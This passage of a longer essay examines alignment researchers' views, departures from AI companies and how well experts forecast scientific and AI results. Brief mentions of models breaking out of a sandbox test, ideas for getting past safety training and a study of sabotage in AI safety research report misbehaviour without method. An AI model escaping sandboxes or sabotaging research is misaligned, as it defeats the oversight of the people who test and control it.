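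Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an optimist who left the field. He had worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and told Transformer that he quit his job in December because he thought current strategies would be enough. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, posted under the name agarriga, he writes that existing tools "will probably suffice" and suggests moving on to problems such as animal suffering and the welfare of digital minds. He is not fully convinced, and he wants Anthropic's alignment team to carry on because he thinks the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. But he thinks it needs fewer people, and acting on that view removed him from the population that a survey of alignment researchers would reach.

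Other departures in 2026 were protests. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". In his statement, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he says that he had spent three years on pre-training research. He did not work on alignment, so his departure would not change the results of a survey limited to alignment researchers.

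David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. He thinks AI companies are not careful enough and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He also said the company's culture was broken, in an interview with Simon for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's complaint is mainly about how a company uses safety work, so someone could share it and still think the research itself was going well.

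Researchers who leave an AI company don't always leave the field. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explains the move by saying that outsiders need to see what is happening inside the companies. Benton would drop out of a survey of company staff but remain in a survey of the whole field. If many worried researchers made the same move, company staff would seem more hopeful and people at independent organisations more worried, while opinion across the field stayed the same.

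Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has asked safety-minded researchers to quit frontier AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI has already lost many of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that its staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). He suspected that many of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them. Senior safety staff also left in 2026, including the head of safety systems (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). A list of departures can't show how many were protests, because people also leave for better jobs or after a reorganisation.

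Researchers who stay at AI companies can also lack confidence in alignment progress. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams and said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

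Marks's observation, if it is accurate, can be read in the same two ways as Field's survey. Senior staff may worry more because they know more. But many of them may also have entered the field when there was little money in it, and few people would have done that unless they were already worried. Benton notes that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade.

The field also changes as new people join. About 60% of AE Studio's respondents in 2024 had been involved in alignment for less than two years. If that is typical, a survey repeated after two years would reach many people who weren't in the field the first time, so a change in the results could come entirely from the newcomers.

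### What employers reward

Researchers at AI companies have financial reasons to believe the risks are manageable, particularly if they own shares. Bengio, who worked at a university, describes an emotional pressure with a similar effect. He says he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm.

But companies can also benefit from alarming claims, because a technology powerful enough to be dangerous sounds valuable. Some of the sceptics Field and colleagues interviewed thought companies exaggerated what their systems could do in order to please investors. Coxon responded to this suspicion in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still has a financial stake in the industry through his OpenAI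 shares.

Independent researchers have different incentives because they depend on people who fund work on AI risk. agarriga argues that people working on a problem have a reason to make it seem bigger, because this protects their jobs and their sense of importance. But a researcher who told funders that alignment was hopeless might also struggle to get a grant. Independent researchers therefore benefit from describing the problem as serious but solvable, which is also what most people believed when they entered the field.

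None of this shows that anyone is wrong, but a statement deserves extra weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Hubinger said, while his employer was preparing to sell shares to the public, that it had no plan for superintelligence, which is hard to dismiss as advertising. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the field no longer needed people like him. Each may be more credible for speaking against his apparent interests, but they disagree, and their incentives don't show which of them is right.

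### When people keep their doubts to themselves

AE Studio found that alignment researchers misjudged one another's opinions, and pluralistic ignorance is one possible explanation. Suppose seven members of a team of ten doubt that their research plan will work, but each will say so only after two colleagues have. Nobody speaks first, so each of the seven hears no doubts, concludes that the others are confident and stays quiet. The team appears to support the plan even though most of its members doubt it will work.

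If fear of ridicule and lost funding keeps academics who take self-improving AI seriously from discussing it at work, each of them will think their colleagues more sceptical than they really are. Fear of punishment may matter less at the companies, where interviewees said leaders encouraged open discussion. But doubts can also stay hidden for another reason. In remarks that Bengio quotes, Coxon says many colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and that the best they could do was to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who saw them working hard on the next model might reasonably assume they were comfortable with it.

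This makes people's reports about their colleagues unreliable. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that others in their organisation held similar views, and Field's group took this as a sign that the interviews reflected wider opinion there. But interviewees can report only what their colleagues have been willing to say. Departures can prolong the silence. If one of the seven doubters on the team resigns quietly, the other six have one fewer colleague who might have spoken first.

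## How well do scientists predict results in their own fields?

Most of what alignment researchers forecast hasn't happened yet, so it's hard to say how good their forecasts are. In several other fields, scientists have made forecasts and then learned the answers. They did well on some kinds of question and badly on others, and seniority made surprisingly little difference to their accuracy.

### Forecasting one experiment

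DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast the unreleased results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers had spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn, scoring a point for each pair. The workers were split into 18 groups, which differed only in how the researchers tried to motivate them. For example, some earned a few cents for every 100 points and others raised money for charity. The academics saw the average scores of three groups and forecast those of the other 15. Of the 314 economists and psychologists contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts.

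The academics' average forecast was off by 93 points, or about 5% of the typical score, while a typical individual was off by 169 points. For any one group of workers, 37% of the academics usually came closer than the average forecast. But they were different academics each time, so 96% did worse than the average forecast over all 15 groups combined.

These results also show that the academics shared much of their error. Averaging five forecasts cut the error from 169 points to 114, averaging 20 cut it to 99, and averaging all 208 cut it only to 93. If their mistakes had been independent, averaging all 208 would have cut it to about 12. The pattern fits a correlation of about 0.3 between any two people's errors. At that correlation, by the formula for effective sample size, the average of the 208 forecasts was only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. This estimate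 is rough because the formula is for squared errors, and the errors reported here are absolute.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations were no more accurate than others, though their colleagues had expected them to be. Having written a paper on the kind of incentive in question didn't help either. Someone's accuracy in forecasting one group's score was a better guide than these credentials to the accuracy of their other forecasts, particularly among people who weren't academics. Using clues like this, DellaVigna and Pope picked out a fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, who beat the typical academic by 15%.

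Undergraduates, business students and online workers also forecast the results. Their forecasts were off by more points on average than the academics' were, but they ranked the incentives by effectiveness just as well. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

Training mattered more in another experiment. For *Can large language models help predict results*, 223 people at the University of Auckland forecast the results of a complex behavioural study in 2023. Their initial forecasts, made before they had help from either ChatGPT or the internet, had a median squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.09 for a group of researchers. Their individual forecasts also correlated less with the real results, averaging 0.38 against the researchers' 0.61. Averaging helped here too, as the ChatGPT group's combined initial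 forecasts had a squared error of only 0.13.

### Which findings will hold up?

Researchers can also forecast whether repeating a published experiment will give the same result. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four large replication projects. Anna Dreber and colleagues collected the earliest forecasts, for psychology, and Camerer and colleagues collected those for economics and for social science papers in *Science* and *Nature*.

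In each project, researchers first stated the probability that each finding would replicate. They then traded contracts that paid one token if it did and nothing if it didn't, so the final price served as the group's forecast. The table counts a forecast as right if it was at least 50% for a finding that replicated, or below 50% for one that didn't. The last column shows how many findings a person would have got right by always predicting the outcome that turned out to be more common in that row.

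| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 15 | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) | 25 (63%) |
| Economics | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%) |
| *Science* and *Nature* papers | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
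| All four | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 53 (51%) |

The forecasters clearly knew something about which findings would replicate, but their advantage varied. Predicting that every replication would fail would have beaten the survey in the first psychology project, and predicting that every one would succeed would have matched the researchers in economics. Across all four projects, the markets got seven more findings right than the surveys, a difference that could easily be chance.

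For yes-or-no predictions of whether a finding will replicate, a simple rule based on the original p-value does as well as the markets. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Those rates imply that someone who predicted replication only for the first group would have been right about 75 times out of 103, as often as the markets were. The traders had links to the original papers, so their prices may partly reflect the p-values. Unlike the rule, prices can also distinguish a 55% chance of replication from a 95% chance.

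The forecasters were also too optimistic. The average market price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The forecasters were right more often when they expected a finding to fail than when they expected it to replicate. Of the 31 findings that the markets priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate. Of the 72 that they priced at 50% or more, 25 failed. Some of the findings that failed may still be true, because two of the projects used samples too small to reliably detect an effect much weaker than the original paper had reported.

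Anyone making such forecasts today has a better starting point. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* puts the success rate in the large social science projects at around 50%, which a forecaster can adjust for the details of the study.

### Cancer researchers and their optimism

Cancer researchers did much worse. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) surveyed 138 experts and 58 trainees about the first six mouse experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat. On average, respondents gave each repeat a 75% chance of again finding a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance of finding an effect as large as the original. When the study came out, five of the six repeats had reported results, and none met either standard.

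The experts' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.55 on the question about significance. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Their forecasts of effect size scored 0.26, about the same as answering 50%. Their score across both questions was 0.40, and only a fifth of the experts beat 0.25.

Five results are very few, but it is unlikely that all five repeats failed by chance alone. If each had a 75% chance of success, independent of the others, all five would fail about once in a thousand times. The failures may not have been independent, though. Other scientists argued about whether the repeats had followed the original methods closely enough, and two of the repeats were deemed uninterpretable.

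The forecasters might therefore have judged the original findings correctly but underestimated how hard it is to repeat an experiment in another laboratory. The project's later history makes this plausible. It set out to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021). The data needed to calculate the original effects and choose a suitable sample size were publicly accessible for only four of the 193.

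Experts did slightly worse on the studies closest to their own work, scoring 0.61 on significance compared with 0.52 on other studies (lower is better), although the gap could be due to chance. More confident people were less accurate. Scientists with a higher h-index, which measures how much they have published and how often others cite it, were somewhat more accurate, mainly because they were more pessimistic. But when every repeat fails, a habitual pessimist scores as well as a good judge, so we can't tell from the data which these scientists were.

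### Trends over months

Social trends, unlike controlled experiments, depend on whatever happens next in the world. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues ran two tournaments in which social scientists forecast trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. The scientists received past data for each trend before they began.

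The social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a measure would return to its historical average, stay at its latest value or continue in a straight line. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. A social scientist may understand the causes of polarisation well and still not know which of them will be at work in the coming months.

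The more accurate scientists tended to have expertise in the subject they were forecasting, work across disciplines, use simpler models and base their forecasts on past data. But knowledge of the subject had made no difference to forecasts of the key-pressing experiment, and may even have made the cancer researchers' forecasts worse. Specialists on a topic are therefore not necessarily the best people to forecast it.

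### When will someone settle P versus NP?

Theoretical computer scientists have forecast for decades when someone will settle P versus NP, which asks whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled colleagues and other interested people about it three times. For the first poll, Gasarch (2002) posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he happened to have, until he had 100 replies. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch published the results of the third in 2019 in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

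| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 9% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The share of poll respondents who believed that P and NP are different seems to have risen from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, mostly because fewer people said they were unsure. Among those who gave a definite answer, the share hardly changed. In 2002, 22% of respondents said they didn't know. Almost no one did in 2012, and the 2019 poll used an online form on which people ticked a box for yes or no.

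Respondents also said when they thought someone would settle the question. In 2002, five people expected this before 2010 and 12 more expected it in the 2010s. All 17, more than a fifth of the 79 people who answered directly, were wrong. Most of the others named dates that are still to come. The share expecting an answer by 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. The rise after 2012 amazed Gasarch, because he knew of little or no progress since then. Each poll reached different people, so the mix of respondents may have changed.

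For the 2019 results, Gasarch also separated out people known to have thought seriously about the problem. Of these experts, 99% believed that P and NP are different, but they split 55% to 45% on whether an answer would come before or after 2100. The other respondents were more hopeful, with 69% expecting an answer before 2100. When a survey asks a field both what is true and when it will be proved, agreement on the first question may not extend to the second.

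One respondent, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, joked that he would "always say 50 years in the future". He was treating a proof as equally likely to arrive in any year, so the expected wait stays the same no matter how many years have passed.

Forecasters can also ignore the mathematics and ask how long conjectures usually stay open. The blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) compares two ways of doing this. One assumes that today is a random moment in the time a conjecture stays open, so a conjecture that has been open for t years has a t/(t + 50) chance of staying open for another 50. The other uses data about past conjectures and gives about a 2% chance of a solution each year, which means a 36% chance of staying open for another 50 years, whatever the conjecture's age. The random-moment rule gives 67% for a conjecture that has been open for a century, and about 52%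 in 2026 for P versus NP, which dates from 1971. Both rules assume that the future will resemble the past, but in 2026 AI systems began proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

### The hypotheses that fell in October 2026

Theorists had also made more specific predictions about two problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. This takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of failing to do much better, theorists adopted the hypotheses that no method can reduce either exponent.

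If a faster method for some problem would also give a faster method for 3SUM, and 3SUM is hard, then that problem must be hard too. Theorists found many such connections, called reductions, and used them with these hypotheses to explain why no one had found faster methods for many problems.

In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They gave a method for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps and one for all-pairs shortest paths that takes about n^2.9995. The AI model Claude had discovered the underlying algorithm, which the two authors then simplified and strengthened. That algorithm speeds up a related problem about triangles in networks, which many theorists had considered one of the most reliably hard in the field. Many other problems also became faster to solve, because the reductions theorists had used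 to argue that they were hard carried over the speedup.

The theorists were wrong by very little. If we ignore constant factors, the new method for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, and the list would need roughly 10^376 numbers before the method ran twice as fast. It is still right to say that 3SUM takes "about n² steps in practice", but the hypothesis ruled out any reduction in the exponent, and people had used it in that form.

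The main evidence for the hypotheses had been that nobody could do better. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities and failed. Such failures show that a problem is hard for people using the methods they know. They are much weaker evidence that no method exists, and hardly any evidence about what a new kind of researcher might find.

About two years earlier, Gasarch had written that he believed both hypotheses, as well as the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem takes exponentially many steps to solve. He noted that all three were "widely believed". OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis later in October. On 1 November, Gasarch published his old notes and gave himself one out of four, because the Unique Games Conjecture, about problems that are hard even to solve approximately, had turned out to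 be true. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), he and Fortnow joked that three chapters of his new textbook were already obsolete.

The field had been confident about three statements that proved false, but was more divided over the Unique Games Conjecture, which proved true. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, recalls that many of Moshkovitz's colleagues doubted the conjecture during the years she spent trying to prove it. The field's record is a little less bad than it looks, because a single algorithm refuted both the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, so they hardly count as separate mistakes.

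Gasarch also missed a possibility. In October, OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch wondered whether someone would soon improve on this, or whether a long period without improvement would suggest that it was the best possible. Within about five weeks, OpenAI proved that no method using ordinary arithmetic operations can do better. Gasarch wrote that this had never occurred to him, so if he had run a poll on the subject that October, he would presumably have left that answer out.

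### Two experts, one set of results

An expert's expectations about their own field can change within weeks. On 7 October 2026, after OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin took comfort that a proof of P ≠ NP was not among them. On 25 November he wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that such a proof was not far off.

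AI had produced a run of results in the field that week, including Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns calculations using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow called the proof the year's most important result in the field, but he thought it left P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he repeated his long-standing prediction that he would not live to see a proof.

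Fortnow argues that a proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of manageable size. Nobody understands computation well enough to do that, and the VP ≠ VNP proof offers no technique for the general case. He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on reaching the moon. This is a good argument that existing methods won't be enough, but it doesn't settle whether AI systems can invent new ones, and Fortnow's record on that question is weaker. In June, he complained in Computational Complexity (2026) that he couldn't get an AI to produce a fully computer-checked proof of even a trivial fact about P, but the computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP appeared less than six months later.

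In November he wrote that he had failed to imagine AI systems finding proofs so soon and had given up predicting what they would prove next. But he made an exception for P versus NP, which he still believes needs techniques AI won't come up with on its own.

Aaronson and Fortnow both think that P ≠ NP, and they know the same results, but they disagree about whether success on neighbouring problems is good evidence about the hardest one. Alignment researchers disagree in the same way about whether success with today's models is good evidence about superintelligence. Neither forecast about P versus NP will be easy to score, because "not far" has no date and Fortnow gave no probability.

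### How alignment research compares

These studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why some forecasts were good. The best-supported explanation is averaging, because DellaVigna and Pope could compare people's individual forecasts with averages of those same forecasts. The more successful forecasters also had other advantages. Each result they predicted was one of many similar ones, and a fixed rule settled each answer within months or a few years. In the key-pressing experiment, they had also seen some of the results in advance.

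These conditions don't guarantee accurate predictions. The social scientists had plenty of past data, clear outcomes and only months to wait, but they predicted no better than a straight-line extrapolation. P versus NP has a clear outcome, but it is a single problem that has been unsolved for half a century, so theorists still don't know whose judgement to trust.

Alignment researchers get fast feedback on small questions. AI companies release new models every few months and test each one, so a researcher can soon find out whether a particular fix worked. Jan Leike wrote a worried memo in early 2025 and knew by the end of the year that it had held up poorly. But nobody can learn from experience whether a method will control a superintelligence until someone has built one. A good record on small questions is some reason to trust a forecaster on this large one, but perhaps not a strong reason,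 since a theorist could have been right about dozens of minor results and still been wrong about the 3SUM hypothesis.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from a series of similar models, but results can change abruptly from one model to the next. A forecast that Mythos 5.2 would match Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox test would have been wrong by about 36 percentage points. Past evidence can become a poor guide, as decades of failed attempts on 3SUM did once AI systems joined the search. Experience with today's models could likewise become a poor guide as AI systems take over more of the alignment research.

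Outcomes are often less clear than they look. Anthropic can count how often a model breaks out of a sandbox, so a forecast of that number would be easy to score, but it is much harder to settle whether the model is aligned. The cancer project had a milder version of this problem. It was clear that the repeats had failed, but scientists still argued about what the failures meant.

Averaging is the easiest of these advantages to arrange, but it may help alignment researchers less than it helped DellaVigna and Pope's academics. Those academics came from different fields and made their forecasts alone, yet their errors still had a correlation of about 0.3. Alignment is a closely connected field, so its researchers' errors are probably at least as correlated. DellaVigna and Pope got nearly the full benefit of averaging from 20 people. The average forecast of 20 alignment researchers who disagree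 about the basics would probably be more accurate than that of several hundred who have learned from one another.

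## How well have AI and alignment researchers predicted AI?

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked. Most are about what AI systems can do, and people have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. Researchers have made far fewer forecasts about the results of alignment experiments. They seem to predict these results poorly too, but they don't err as clearly in one direction.

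### The Expert Survey's milestones

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks when AI will reach dozens of milestones. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of the answers with what happened, but a few are easy to check. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop worker. No robot could, and AI Impacts was still asking about this milestone in 2023. Respondents also gave even odds that by about 2059 AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. In 2026, AI systems proved several theorems of that standard. The milestone also required the AI to come up with the theorems itself, so on a strict reading AI may not have reached it, but 2059 now looks much too late.

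Respondents were therefore too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about mathematics. Two milestones aren't enough to show which mistake was more common. If the dates were well calibrated, about half of the milestones would arrive before the date by which respondents gave them even odds, and half after it. Checking this would require the whole list of milestones.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, designed to use milestones that could plausibly be checked against events. Its combined forecast for human-level AI gave a 50% chance by 2060, about the same as in 2016, and people who answered both surveys had not significantly changed their forecasts. In 2022 the Expert Survey's forecast was still close to 2060, but by late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, it had moved to 2047. A forecast that stays the same across surveys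 can look reliable just because respondents have not yet seen the evidence that will change it.

### Four AI results in the Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject specialists and superforecasters 172 questions. Thirty-eight of the questions have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the results concerned AI, and the table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

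| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 25% chance happen quite often, so no single row proves that the forecasters made a mistake. The four results together are stronger evidence of one, because the chance of all four happening could not exceed the chance of the least likely, which the specialists put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. But all four came from the same few years of progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

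The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster progress, but they did worse on climate technology for the same reason. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over the resolved questions, specialists answering in their own subject were about as accurate as superforecasters.

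Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Using the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that still wasn't enough to show an advantage over the trend rule.

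### An expert panel overtaken within weeks

Murphy and colleagues set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel partly because public claims about AI rarely lead to precise, falsifiable forecasts. Two of the panel's near-term forecasts already look too low.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score any model would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Since the forecasts were for the best score, the final result can't be lower than 33%.

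The benchmark is an imprecise measure, though, because its organisers keep replacing the problems and, as a reader pointed out, the set in use had only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the panel answered, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. With so few problems, luck matters. A model with a 14% chance of solving each one would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and when many models try, the best score is likely to include some luck. The panel was probably too pessimistic, but the jump from 14% to 33% gives only a rough idea of how far off it was.

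The panel's second forecast used a less erratic measure. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. That already exceeded the public's year-end forecast and was close to the experts'.

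### The AI Digest survey

Forecasters who expected very fast progress did better. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed their answers. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI considers this combination of views fairly common in the AI safety community, though the respondents were not a sample of alignment researchers.

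| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
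| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks. That is fair for three of the five benchmarks, but the forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score appeared to be 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes the error almost 13 points.

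The overall forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this also seems to have been partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The 40% combines forecasts made before the announcement, whose median was about 30% too low, with forecasts made afterwards, whose median was about 10% too high.

The revenue forecast was the worst. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. On this question, 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the answer, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks.

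Only one group of questions was close to AI safety. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in each of four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The forecast for the fourth area, persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped it from its framework, which is a risk with any forecast about a company's own safety ratings.

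The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, on a naive reading, accurate benchmark forecasts mean AI is roughly on track to reach human level in 2030, as the respondents predicted. But it notes that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so their accuracy on benchmarks can't show which group is right about 2030. The 2026 round closed on 25 January, and nobody can score it until the year ends.

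### Developers who felt faster

A randomised trial suggests that people judge AI's effect on their own work no better than they predict a benchmark score a year ahead. Between February and June 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). Together they picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI.

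*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract, which Willison reproduces. Machine-learning experts had forecast that AI would cut the time by 38%. The developers believed it had cut the time by 20%, as Dubach reports in a review of the evidence on coding tools.

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but in February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable because more and more developers had refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. This is another case of non-response bias. The developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to stay away, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. METR now thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but *An update from the study that said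 devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

The newer data also contain a hint that developers can predict which tasks AI will help with, even though they badly misjudged the total benefit in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimates that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, but 12% faster where developers had predicted large savings.

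The 2025 result is weak evidence about today's tools, but the gap between perceived and measured productivity is a reason to be cautious about any researcher's account of how much AI helps. When Anthropic's alignment managers said they would rather lose 10–25% of their staff than their AI tools, they were reporting a belief about productivity that nobody had tested by timing their teams with and without the tools.

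### Guessing which idea will work

Surveys that ask which research directions are promising assume that researchers can judge ideas before anyone tries them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this on 45 pairs of published ideas in language-model research. A pair might be two ways to get past a model's safety training. Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, predicted which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Most of them had published on the topic they judged.

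The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 49%. The best researcher on each topic scored 60% overall, but Wen and colleagues picked those people by their scores on the same questions, which inflates the figure. The researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts evidently had little shared knowledge of the answers that combining their votes could reveal.

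Because they judged only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds. They also spent only nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues describe the set as challenging. Still, the answers were partly predictable, since a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64% of the same pairs right and 77% of a much larger set.

Other kinds of question are easier. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people given background evidence about 100 AI-related advances answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Many of the advances had already happened. Participants were supposed to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the news.

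Researchers don't seem to predict their own experiments much better. For each of six AI safety experiments in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, forecast the main results, and their forecasts were poor.

### The emergent misalignment survey

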